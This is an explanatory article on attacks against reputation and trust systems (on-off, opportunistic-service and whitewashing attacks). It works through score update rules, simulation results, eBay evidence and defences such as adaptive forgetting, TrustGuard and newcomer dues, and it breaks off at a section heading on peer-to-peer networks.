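# On-off, opportunistic-service and whitewashing attacks on trust systems, and what happens to them when reputation does not decide who is chosen

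## How trust scores work and where they can be exploited

A trust system scores the providers of a service on their past conduct so that consumers, the people or machines that request the service and bear the harm if it is bad, can avoid bad providers. Star ratings for sellers on an online marketplace are a familiar example. Computers in a file-sharing network use such scores to choose a download source, and battery-powered radios use them to choose a neighbour that will pass their messages on. Many technical papers call the provider the "trustee" and the consumer the "trustor".

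A provider's trust score depends on its own behaviour, so a dishonest provider that understands how the score changes can plan its behaviour to cheat and still receive requests. The literature describes three standard strategies for doing this, the on-off attack, the opportunistic-service attack and whitewashing. What each one exploits depends on how scores are calculated and how consumers use them.

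### The loop

Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems*, divide the work of a trust system into gathering information, calculating a score, updating and spreading it, and applying it. For a provider that handles one request after another, this work forms a loop:

1. The provider serves a consumer, well or badly.
2. The consumer rates the service.
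3. The system updates the provider's score with the new rating.
4. The score influences who gets the next request.

Some consumers rate by hand, as eBay buyers do when they mark a sale positive, neutral or negative. Elsewhere software does the rating, since a device can observe whether an interaction succeeded (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*). Neither method separates malice from bad luck. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an honest provider also fails occasionally, because its bandwidth fluctuates or a server goes down. A system that expelled every provider at its first failure would soon run out of honest ones, so practical systems tolerate some failures. Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off in deciding how much to tolerate. The more firmly a system resists providers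 that swing between good and bad conduct, the harder it becomes for newcomers and reformed offenders to win acceptance.

A consumer can keep private scores based only on its own dealings. But each consumer in a large network has dealt with only a few of the providers, so most systems let consumers pool their ratings into a shared score, called reputation. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes two ways to do this. In a centralised system, a reputation centre collects all ratings and publishes a score for everybody. In a distributed system, which has no centre, a consumer that wants to judge a provider asks other members for their ratings. It often asks only the members in its neighbourhood, because reaching everyone would take too many resources.

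### Why a valid identity is not enough

Conventional computer security checks identity and permission. A certificate ties a cryptographic key to a name, and a signature shows that the key's holder sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Neither is evidence that the holder will do a good job.

Jøsang describes this using the distinction between "hard" and "soft" security, which Rasmussen and Jansson drew in 1996. Hard security covers mechanisms such as authentication and access control, which let the owner of a resource keep unauthorised parties out. The consumer of an online service has the reverse problem, because the danger comes from the party offering the resource. Often there is no written policy for that party to violate, and misleading customers may not even be illegal where it operates. Soft security therefore relies on members of the community to judge one another's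 conduct and reward or shun each other accordingly. Jøsang illustrates the gap between the two with the padlock symbol in web browsers. Banks once told their customers to look for it, but browsers also displayed it on phishing sites.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) observe in *The Beta Reputation System* that in electronic commerce it is often unclear whose law applies, and that going to court often costs more than the contract was worth. They present reputation as a substitute for legal enforcement that informs the next buyer and gives the seller a reason to behave.

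The attacker against a trust system is therefore normally an insider. Hoffman and colleagues assume throughout that attackers have legitimate access to the system and take part according to its specifications, so checks on who may join will not stop them.

### Where the attacks arise

File sharing was one of the first uses of reputation scores. In a peer-to-peer network, every user's computer can supply files to the others. Jøsang notes that this lets malicious software get past firewalls and lets "free riders" download without contributing. Reputation scores were an obvious remedy because they let a computer look for the most reliable source of a file.

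A similar problem arises in ad hoc networks, where devices relay one another's radio messages without fixed infrastructure. Each device depends on neighbours that could drop its messages to save power. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, built a trust system for these networks, identified attacks against it and tested defences in simulation. In sensor networks, which consist of many small measuring devices, an intruder may also capture a device that the network already accepts. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* deals with captured devices that switch between good and bad behaviour as opportunities arise, while remaining trusted.

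In the Internet of Things, the providers are household appliances, vehicles and other connected objects. Chen, Bao and Guo, in *Trust-based Service Management for Social Internet of Things Systems*, model devices that look for trustworthy partners whenever they come within reach of one another. Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, gives an example with physical stakes, a platoon of vehicles driving close together to save fuel, where one member that suddenly brakes or accelerates could cause several crashes.

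In online markets, a good score directly earns sellers money, and the same mechanism has recently spread to markets of AI agents, which are programs that buy data, computation or finished work from one another. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 days of payments between such buyers and providers on 16 blockchains and counted 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. Payments this small are not worth suing over, and few buyers would pay for a careful inspection. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, therefore includes a registry of feedback as well as one of identities, and a third through which agents can request independent checks of their work. Its contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

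*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains why these markets rely so heavily on the score. A conventional platform can suspend a seller, demand business credentials or hold somebody legally liable. An agent with no verified person or company behind it may have little to lose except its reputation.

### An update rule

Designers have proposed many formulas for the third step of the loop. A simple one is enough to work through the attacks:

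new score = f × old score + (1 − f) × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad. The forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, is the weight an update gives to the old score, and the newest outcome gets the remaining 1 − f. A score that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range.

If f = 0.9 and a provider's score is 0.80, a bad service lowers the score to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, while a good one raises it to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. Each update moves the score a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome.

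Applied repeatedly, the rule produces a weighted average of all the provider's outcomes, with less weight on older ones. At f = 0.9, the newest outcome has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081, so the last seven outcomes make up slightly more than half of the score. With a smaller f, new outcomes change the score more and old ones fade faster. The rule discounts old outcomes because providers change, and Jøsang and Ismail argue that old feedback may no longer be relevant to how an agent behaves now.

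The rule also needs a starting score for newcomers. At f = 0.9, the starting score still carries about 12 percent of the weight in the score after twenty requests. Jøsang suggests using a fixed default or the community's current average, and adds that an operator can lower the starting score to make entry harder or raise it to make entry easier.

The common alternative is the beta reputation score of Jøsang and Ismail. It counts r good and s bad outcomes and sets the score to (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), so seven good services and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8. To gradually forget old outcomes, the system shrinks both counts before adding each new one.

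### From score to request

The selection rule determines which provider gets a request, so the same scores can lead to very different allocations under different rules. Suppose provider A has a score of 0.9, B has 0.6 and C has 0.3.

| Selection rule | How a request finds its provider | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | The consumer takes the top scorer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
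| Probability proportional to score | The consumer draws at random, weighted by score | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Eligibility threshold (here 0.5) | The consumer draws evenly among providers at or above the threshold | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Random | The consumer draws evenly among all providers | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| No choice by the consumer | Providers decide for themselves whether to serve | Depends on who takes the request | Depends on who takes the request | Depends on who takes the request |

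*Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions* (2024) describes choosing the highest-scoring provider as the conventional approach, in which the consumer gathers information about the candidates and then selects the most reliable. With this approach, the top provider gets all the work and nobody learns anything new about the rest. Choosing providers in proportion to their scores spreads the requests and gives a low scorer some chance to improve.

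An eligibility threshold is the lowest score at which a provider still receives requests. Buhnova lists thresholds and ranking among the usual ways to reach a decision, and notes that a threshold may change over time. Hoffman and colleagues report that some systems convert a finely graded score into a yes or no because people find that easier to act on. The threshold can also depend on the stakes. In a scheme that Manchala published in 1998, which Jøsang summarises, a consumer requires a better transaction history for a more expensive purchase.

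Choosing partners at random requires no trust scores, and it can also happen because scores are missing. Fan and colleagues warn that participants who rely only on their own few past dealings may often end up choosing at random.

Create Assemblies (CA), in the last row of the table, is a trust model for open networks of software agents that reverses the usual roles. The consumer broadcasts its request to all nearby providers, and each provider judges whether it has the skill to do the task. Consumers therefore do not select providers, as *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states.

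Real markets seldom follow a single rule for how reputation affects demand. Gatta and colleagues leave the rule open in their model and assume only that demand does not fall when a provider's reputation improves or when the track record behind it grows longer. The second assumption matters because a score of 0.9 looks the same under the update rule above whether it follows three sales or three thousand, although a sensible buyer would treat the two differently.

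### The attacker and its options

In all three strategies, the attacker is a provider that gains more from serving badly than from serving well. Sometimes it gains by saving effort. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model* describes the typical malicious node as one that serves badly to save its own resources while still using the services of others. In a market the gain is money, since a seller who ships nothing keeps both the price and the goods. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish such selfish attackers from malicious ones, who want to damage other participants or the system itself. The gains and losses in the three attacks fit selfish attackers best, though a malicious attacker may also want to keep its score up for a while to reach more victims.

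This provider controls how it behaves on each request, and in many systems it can also get a new identity. It does not control the update rule, the selection rule or what honest consumers report.

In an on-off attack, a provider alternates good and bad service so that its score stays high enough to keep receiving requests. In an opportunistic-service attack, it provides good service when its score is low and bad service once the score has recovered. In whitewashing, it abandons an identity with a bad record and rejoins under a new one. These attacks are worth the effort only if the score affects who gets the next request.

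Papers use these terms somewhat differently. Buhnova describes on-off switching as random, which distinguishes it from the opportunistic-service attack, where the provider's own score triggers the switch. Hoffman and colleagues classify whitewashing as a "self-serving" attack.

On-off, opportunistic-service and whitewashing attacks still work when every consumer rates truthfully and nobody can tamper with the record. Other attacks corrupt the ratings themselves. In bad-mouthing, a group of raters gives a good provider bad ratings, and in ballot-stuffing, a group gives a bad provider good ones. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once, and these can then rate each other. Whitewashing also depends on new identities being easy to get, but the whitewasher uses them one after another.

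False ratings are also a serious problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 registries, found feedback with signs of Sybil activity on 81 percent of the properly registered Ethereum agents that offered a working service. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the suspect entries lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues, cited in *AgentValve*, found that one feedback record with the top mark was enough to lift the median rated agent over a trust threshold of 90 on every blockchain they measured.

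A fraudster can combine the methods. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

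## Alternating good and bad service: on-off and opportunistic-service attacks

An on-off attacker first builds a score high enough to attract requests. It then cheats until one more bad service would lose it those requests, and serves well until it can cheat again without losing them. The update rule given above can be used to calculate how often it can cheat.

### Build, cheat, rebuild

Suppose the forgetting factor f is 0.9 and consumers send requests only to providers with a score of at least 0.6. A newcomer starts with a score of 0.6. If it cheated immediately, its score would fall to 0.54 and it would stop receiving requests. Two good services raise its score to 0.64 and then 0.676. It can then cheat once and still have a score of 0.608. Two more good services raise the score to 0.683, the next cheat lowers it to 0.615, and the provider can keep repeating this pattern.

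Each round ends slightly higher than the one before, and the scores settle at a level that is easy to calculate. Say the provider gives K good services for every bad one, and let P be the peak score, just before each cheat. The cheat lowers the score to f × P. Every good service then shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by the factor f, so after K good services the gap is f^K × (1 − f × P). Once the cycle has settled, the score is back at P, and therefore

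1 − P = f^K × (1 − f × P)

which gives

P = (1 − f^K) / (1 − f^(K+1))

The low point is f times that. For f = 0.9 the numbers are:

| Good services per bad one (K) | Share of bad services | Peak score | Low point | Stays at or above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.526 | 0.474 | No |
| 2 | 33% | 0.701 | 0.631 | Yes |
| 3 | 25% | 0.788 | 0.709 | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 0.840 | 0.756 | Yes |
| 9 | 10% | 0.941 | 0.846 | Yes |

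The attack fails if the provider alternates one good service with one bad one. With two good services for each bad one, however, the score never falls below 0.631 once it settles, so the provider can keep giving bad service one time in three indefinitely. A consumer who looks up this provider finds a score between 0.63 and 0.70, which an honest but mediocre provider might also have.

The table also shows that a provider with a higher score needs more good services to make up for each bad one. At score s, a bad service lowers the score by (1 − f) × s and a good one raises it by (1 − f) × (1 − s). Keeping the score level therefore takes s / (1 − s) good services per bad one, which is 1.5 at a score of 0.6, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. An attacker that only has to clear a threshold can cheat most often by staying just above it. If consumers always choose the provider with the highest score, a single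 rival with a steady score of 0.95 is enough to leave this attacker without work.

Forgetting limits how long an old good record can protect a provider that starts cheating. Under the beta score of Jøsang and Ismail without forgetting, a provider with 100 good services and no bad ones can cheat 66 times in a row and still score above 0.6. Under the update rule with f = 0.9, even a provider with a perfect score stays above 0.6 for only four bad services in a row. But forgetting does nothing against steady alternation, because the good services that offset each cheat are always recent.

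### Letting the score decide when to cheat

The opportunistic-service attack uses the same idea, but the provider watches its own score instead of counting services. In a simple version, it cheats whenever its score would still be at or above the threshold afterwards. With f = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, it cheats at any score of 0.667 or more.

A provider whose score starts at 0.80 can cheat twice straight away, which lowers the score to 0.72 and then 0.648. One good service raises it to 0.683, enough for another cheat. After that, the provider mostly needs two good services per bad one, as before, but about one time in eleven the score has risen enough that one good service is sufficient. The pattern settles at 11 bad services in every 32 requests, or 34.4 percent.

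That is barely more than the fixed pattern's one in three. The advantage grows when scores change slowly. With f = 0.99, a provider that gives a fixed number of good services per bad one can still cheat on only one in three requests, while a provider that follows its score can cheat on more than 39 percent.

With a threshold of 0.6, no strategy reaches 40 percent. To see why, average the update rule over a long run of requests. The old scores and the new scores are the same list of numbers shifted by one step, so in the long run they have the same average, A. If G is the share of good services, the rule becomes

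A = f × A + (1 − f) × G

and so A = G. The long-run average score equals the share of good services, whatever order they come in. A provider that never drops below the threshold has an average score above it. Its good share is then above the threshold too, and its bad share stays below 1 − threshold.

The score-watching provider comes close to that limit. It serves well only when its score is below threshold / f, and a good service then raises the score to less than 1 − f above the threshold. Its average score ends up between the threshold and the threshold plus 1 − f, so the share of its services that are bad is between f − threshold and 1 − threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, that is 30 to 40 percent for f = 0.9 and 39 to 40 percent for f = 0.99.

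This makes f hard to choose. A longer memory keeps honest providers' scores steady but lets the attacker get closer to the limit. With a shorter memory, each cheat lowers the attacker's score more. If f is lower than the threshold, a single failure makes a provider ineligible, whether it cheated or failed by accident.

Other trust models share this weakness. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a provider that cheats in cycles can always find a cycle length that works indefinitely against FIRE, Regret, Yu and Singh's model, and a family of probabilistic models. They also proved that no single finite cycle length works forever against another model, AER, in which the number of good services needed to reach a given score rises with every cycle. The AER result does not rule out attackers that lengthen their cycles as they go or settle for a few rounds.

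### How authors define the two attacks

Sun and colleagues (2006) say that an on-off attacker aims to do damage while staying undetected. Li, Meng and Kwok (2018), in *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks*, add that the attacker wants its periods of bad behavior to pass for temporary errors.

Buhnova's on-off attacker switches between good and bad service at random. Buhnova defines the opportunistic-service attack only by its repair phase and does not state the cheating that made the repair necessary. *Trust-Based Service Management for Service-Oriented Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Wang, 2016) also treats random attacks and opportunistic-service attacks as separate problems.

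*TrustGuard*, by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, describes a trust system for peer-to-peer networks and compares several patterns of bad behaviour. For each pattern, it measures how far a provider's actual conduct exceeds its score on average, a gap the attacker wants to keep as small as possible. Switching between good and bad at regular intervals produced the smallest gap. The gap was 2.28 times as large when the attacker switched at random intervals, and 1.36 times as large when its behaviour slid smoothly up and down. An evaluation that uses only random switching therefore tests a defence against a fairly weak attacker.

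A provider can also serve some consumers well and others badly, instead of changing its behavior over time. Li and colleagues studied networks of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch for break-ins and ask one another how serious an alarm is. To check its partners, each detector sometimes sends them an alarm whose severity it already knows. In Li and colleagues' attack, a malicious detector answers some partners truthfully and misleads others, so a third detector that asks them about it gets contradictory opinions. In both a simulated and a real network, some malicious detectors kept their reputations and were not detected promptly. Buhnova calls a very similar strategy the discriminatory attack.

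Li and colleagues also point to earlier work on detectors that can tell test alarms from real ones. Such a detector answers the tests honestly and lies the rest of the time, so it does not need to alternate between periods of good and bad service.

### Choosing the best moment to cheat

So far we have assumed that every request is worth the same, that every rating arrives immediately, and that the provider means to stay in business. If we drop any of these assumptions, the provider can time its cheating better.

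An attacker can serve small orders honestly and cheat on large ones. A seller who delivers nine $10 orders and fails to deliver one $500 order has a 90 percent success rate by count, but only about 15 percent by value.

If ratings arrive late, the provider can cheat many times before its score falls. A buyer who pays in advance may need two weeks to conclude that the parcel is not coming, and the seller's score does not drop during that time. The number of victims then depends on how many orders come in before the first complaint, not on f.

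A provider that is about to leave has no reason to keep its score up. In the example, a seller with a score of 0.94 can cheat five times in a row before it stops receiving requests, compared with four if it wants to remain eligible. The difference is bigger for a provider that has served honestly for years only to keep its customers, since that reason is gone on its last day.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested strategies of this kind in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on a random half of their sales, and a third followed a planned strategy. Buyers learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. All sellers charged the same price for the same product. A seller made a quarter of the price as profit on an honest sale, and kept the full price if it shipped nothing.

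A dishonest sale earned four times as much as an honest one, so a seller that cheated on every sale could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales.

Kerr and Cohen ran the market with five trust systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The beta system pools everybody's ratings. In TRAVOS, which is related to the beta system, buyers consult others only while their own experience is limited. Yu and Singh's system also starts from the buyer's own experience, but tracks how much is unknown. In Basic Trunits, the market operator issues units of trust, and a seller must risk some of them on each sale, with larger sales requiring more. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit over the last 500 of 1,000 days, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

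| Trust system | Cheats on a random half of sales | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, opens new accounts | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Always cheats, then opens a new account | Several strategies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 | 723 |
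| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 | 578 |

Random cheating earned less than honesty in every system except Tran and Cohen's. Researchers had often used such simple attackers to show that their systems worked. Cheating on large sales earned more than honesty in four of the five systems. The exception was Basic Trunits, where the trust a seller gains or loses is proportional to the value of the sale. The seller that cheated on large sales also kept its ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a set minimum, so it comes closest to the on-off attacker with K good services per bad one.

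The strategy of 45 honest days followed by 15 dishonest ones did poorly against the beta system and TRAVOS. Kerr and Cohen explain that buyers had found reliable sellers during the first round and preferred them to the cheats' new accounts. Since this strategy includes a change of identity, its profits cannot all come from timing. TRAVOS did worse than the beta system against planned cheating, even though the two calculate scores in much the same way. Once TRAVOS buyers have enough experience of a seller, they stop listening to other buyers and miss their warnings when that seller starts cheating.

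For the last column, each cheating seller ran several strategies at the same time through separate accounts. The seller did not need to know which trust system the market used, because accounts with an unsuitable strategy attracted no buyers and the others made the money.

Two thirds of the sellers in the simulation were dishonest, far more than most markets could survive, which helps the cheats. The trust systems benefit because all buyers reported truthfully and every buyer saw every report. Kerr and Cohen also did not tune the cheats' strategies, so an attacker who did could probably earn more. Each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen say that results varied little between runs.

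The remedy for cheating on large orders is to weight each rating by the value of the transaction. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, scale both the reward and the penalty this way. A handful of $10 sales can then no longer make up for a $500 fraud. This weighting hurts honest sellers of expensive goods, for whom one lost parcel can undo a long record, and sellers of cheap goods, who need many more sales to build a good record.

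### Sellers on eBay

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) assembled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week before its first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage.

This fits a seller that has less to protect once its record is blemished. In the arithmetic above, a cheat also does less damage when the score is already lower. But eBay sales fell much more sharply after the first bad rating than the update rule would suggest, so buyers there were probably reacting to the difference between a spotless record and a blemished one. A provider facing such buyers has a stronger reason to protect a perfect record than one that is merely good.

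Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a reputation they no longer needed. Others may have been honest sellers whose failing businesses led to late deliveries and unanswered emails in the final weeks. The ratings look the same in both cases. Either way, buyers who dealt with a seller shortly before it left got worse service than its overall record would have led them to expect.

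### Defences that change the score

A system can make alternation less advantageous for an attacker by changing how it counts outcomes. Every such change also affects honest providers, because they sometimes fail too and cannot choose when.

If bad outcomes weigh more heavily, an attacker must provide more good services per bad one to maintain its score. Suppose a bad service multiplies the score by 0.7 instead of 0.9, while a good service counts as before. To keep its score at 0.6 or above, the attacker needs ten good services per bad one instead of two, so its share of bad services falls from one in three to one in eleven.

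An honest provider that also fails once in eleven requests, but at random, will fail twice in a row after 132 requests on average. Two failures in a row lower even a perfect score to 0.49, so the honest provider loses its place fairly soon, while the attacker, which schedules its failures, can stay forever. A rival can also do more damage with a false bad rating.

Sun, Han and Liu (2008), in *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks*, address the on-off attack with adaptive forgetting, where the forgetting factor depends on the provider's score. Old outcomes fade quickly while the score is good, so that a good past gives little cover for new cheating, and slowly while it is bad. Li and colleagues describe the same principle, that a good reputation should take a long time to earn and only a few bad actions to lose.

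An honest provider that has fixed a fault recovers just as slowly. If f rises to 0.98 for providers below the threshold, climbing from 0.5 back to 0.6 takes 12 good services, compared with 3 at f = 0.9. With a strict threshold, no consumers choose a provider below it, so it cannot deliver those 12 services.

**Penalties for fluctuation.** Srivatsa and colleagues calculate the score in TrustGuard from three parts:

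score = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

Here R is the provider's average rating in the current period and H summarises its ratings over a number of earlier periods. The last term responds to change, and its weight γ is small when the provider is improving and larger when it is getting worse. In one simulation, Srivatsa and colleagues used α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and a γ of 0.05 for improvement and 0.2 for decline. With these values, a provider with a history of 0.9 that drops to 0.5 in the current period loses an extra 0.08 and ends at 0.74. A provider with a history of 0.5 that jumps to 0.9 gains an extra 0.02 and ends at 0.60.

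An attacker that alternates between good and bad service therefore loses more of its score from bad service than it regains from good service. Its average score falls below its share of good services, whereas the two are equal under the simple update rule. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this loss, which was close to zero in their simulations of a system without these safeguards.

The attacker's penalty depends on how far back H reaches. For attackers that changed behaviour every 10 time units, histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods produced penalties in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. An attacker that knows the length of the history can time its changes in behaviour to minimise the penalty. Long histories take up space, so TrustGuard condenses older periods into averages over longer and longer stretches, which lets eight numbers cover 256 periods. A provider that had behaved badly for 100 time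 units could otherwise recover in 10, but with this method it has to wait until the 256 periods have passed.

This also lowers the scores of honest providers whose quality varies, though not by much if the variation is small. With the weights above and a history of 0.9, a provider that alternates between periods rated 1.0 and 0.8 averages 0.8925, compared with 0.90 for one that is steady at 0.9.

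Srivatsa and colleagues also tried a "pessimistic" history, which weights each past period by one divided by its rating. This gives the harmonic mean of the ratings, which penalizes small variations lightly and large ones heavily. Alternating between 1.0 and 0.8 gives a history of 0.889, close to the ordinary average of 0.9. Alternating between 1.0 and 0.2 gives 0.333, far below the average of 0.6. But this method also penalizes honest providers heavily for rare, severe failures. If a server outage gives an honest provider a rating of 0.05 in one period and its other nine ratings are perfect, its history drops to 0.34 and stays there until the bad period falls out of the record.

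*On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes O2Trust, a system that includes a penalty for past misbehaviour in each node's trust value. An on-off attacker then cannot erase its bad services just by following them with good ones.

The effect on honest nodes depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty that grows with the number of past failures puts long-serving honest nodes at a disadvantage. A node that fails on 2 percent of requests will have 20 failures after 1,000 requests, the same number that an attacker cheating one time in three collects in 60. A penalty based on the rate of failure removes this disadvantage, but the attacker can again work out what rate it can get away with. Salehi-Abari and White proved that a provider that repeatedly cheats and recovers needs more good services to recover each time. This has a similar drawback, because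 a provider with occasional honest breakdowns may also recover more slowly each time.

Some systems give disreputable sellers no way to redeem themselves. In Gaur and Sharma's market, a buyer never again deals with a seller on its disreputable list, and a new seller that cheats before it has built a reputation goes straight onto that list. This prevents sellers from alternating between good and bad service while their score is low, but it also permanently excludes sellers that had one piece of bad luck early on.

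Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust Management for Defending On-Off Attacks*, argue that a trust system must let nodes recover because unintentional errors happen. They show that attackers can abuse existing recovery schemes by passing off deliberate misbehaviour as temporary error. Their scheme is meant to tell the two apart, and they analysed it and tested it in a simulated sensor network.

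The order of a provider's successes and failures can help distinguish accidents from attacks. Accidental failures, such as those caused by a flat battery, happen regardless of the provider's score, while an opportunistic attacker fails almost exclusively when its score is high enough to absorb the loss. A system that looks for this pattern can catch the simple strategies above. An attacker can avoid detection by cheating at random moments and no more often than an honest provider fails. Its record of outcomes then looks like an honest one, and any scheme that uses only outcomes has to treat the two alike. So if a system tolerates one accidental failure in twenty, a careful attacker can cheat on one request in twenty.

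That is much less than one in three, and for many attackers it will not be worth the trouble. But harsher penalties and slower recovery make it more attractive to abandon the old record and return under a new name.

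## Whitewashing: discarding a damaged identity

A whitewasher registers a new account or cryptographic key and continues with a newcomer's score, so it does not have to repair its old score by providing good services.

### When a reset pays

Let W(s) be the future profit a provider can expect with a score of s, let s₀ be the score that newcomers receive, and let C be the identity cost, which includes registration fees, set-up time and anything of value tied to the old account. Starting again pays when

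W(s₀) − C > W(s)

In the earlier market, where the forgetting factor is 0.9 and both the threshold and the newcomers' starting score are 0.6, an on-off attacker can cheat on one request in three, while a whitewasher can cheat on every request. The whitewasher's first bad service lowers its score to 0.54, below the threshold, so it drops that identity and registers another.

In Kerr and Cohen's market, a seller's profit is a quarter of the price on an honest sale and the full price on a dishonest one. At these profits, the on-off attacker averages half the price per order, and the whitewasher averages the full price minus C, the cost of a new identity. Whitewashing is more profitable as long as C is less than half the price of an order. If newcomers start at 0.8, each identity lasts for three cheats, and C can be up to one and a half times the price before whitewashing loses its advantage.

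This calculation assumes that newcomers get orders as quickly as established providers, which is true if consumers choose evenly among all providers above the threshold. If consumers prefer high scores, W(s₀) is smaller. Even so, providers who always cheated and then opened a new account earned more than twice as much as honest ones under all five of Kerr and Cohen's trust systems.

The reset condition also limits how hard a system can punish. A provider can always get W(s₀) − C by starting again, so it can lose at most W(s) − W(s₀) + C from a bad record. If a single fraud brings in more than that, no scoring formula will deter it. The tougher formulas of the previous section lower a cheat's score further, but once the score is below a newcomer's, the extra severity makes no difference to a provider that can re-register cheaply.

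Under the beta score, for example, a newcomer starts at 0.5, so every provider with more bad outcomes than good ones improves its score by re-registering. That includes honest providers that had bad luck early on.

Cheats therefore gain from whitewashing in any system that treats newcomers better than known cheats, unless the identity cost C cancels the advantage. To deter it, an operator can raise C, or it can lower W(s₀) until a newcomer is hardly better off than a known cheat. Lowering W(s₀) also hurts honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

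### Distrust as an entry due

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; published in a journal in 2001) calculates how much payoff players must lose to this distrust. In its model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a share d of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but they can't tell whether a new identifier belongs to a newcomer or to someone who has just discarded an old one.

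With permanent identifiers, players can sustain cooperation by following the rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, if the player is still there. With free identifiers the rule fails, because a cheat comes back as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it.

Collective punishment can restore cooperation in theory, because nobody has a reason to cheat first if all players would then stop cooperating forever. But one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, could then ruin the whole community. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that every player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. A milder version, in which the group punishes everyone for a few rounds and then resumes cooperating, fails in large groups because somebody makes a mistake in almost every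 round.

The arrangement that survives is one in which newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans cheat newcomers some of the time. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1 but has to return as a newcomer and pay the dues again. If slips are rare and veterans cheat newcomers with probability q, the expected loss is

(1 − d) × q × (2 − d)

The first factor is the chance that the player is still around. The last factor is the average loss from being a newcomer. The player loses 2 when the partner is a veteran and 1 when the partner is another newcomer, whom the player could have cheated. Setting the whole product equal to the gain of 1 gives the smallest sufficient dues, q = 1 / ((1 − d)(2 − d)).

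If 10 percent of the players leave each round, q is 0.585. A newcomer then loses 1.05 on average in its first round and later recovers about half of that by cheating newcomers itself. Its net loss is 0.53 out of a lifetime income of 10. The average payoff across the group is 1 − d/(2 − d), so the loss grows with turnover:

| Share of players leaving each round | Chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer | Loss of total payoff |
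|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 76% | 14.3% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the group is large and slips are rare. They first show that veterans must, on average, expect a high enough payoff relative to newcomers that cheating and returning under a new name is unprofitable. They then show that having veterans cheat newcomers creates this gap with the least loss of total payoff. Each such act lowers total payoff by 1 unit but widens the gap by 3, because the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2.

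Charging newcomers dues only after a round in which somebody cheated does little to spare them in a large group. Some accident triggers the dues nearly every time, and one more deliberate act of cheating hardly changes the total.

The second step of the proof implies that a scheme that starts newcomers on small transactions is less efficient than one in which they give something of value to veterans, because a trade that never happens benefits nobody. Friedman and Resnick describe markets where such transfers arose on their own. On eBay, sellers made newcomers wait for a cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers immediately. Among people who traded playing cards online, the person without a reputation had to send the card first.

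Their model assumes that all players are alike, but in reality distrust harms some people more than others. They cite an online support group of about 400 members, mostly parents of premature babies, in which a girl had posed as such a parent for months. Afterwards, the group asked members for information so that a coordinator could verify them, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers. A parent who needs help for only a few weeks does not stay long enough to make up for being distrusted at first.

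### Whitewashing in peer-to-peer networks

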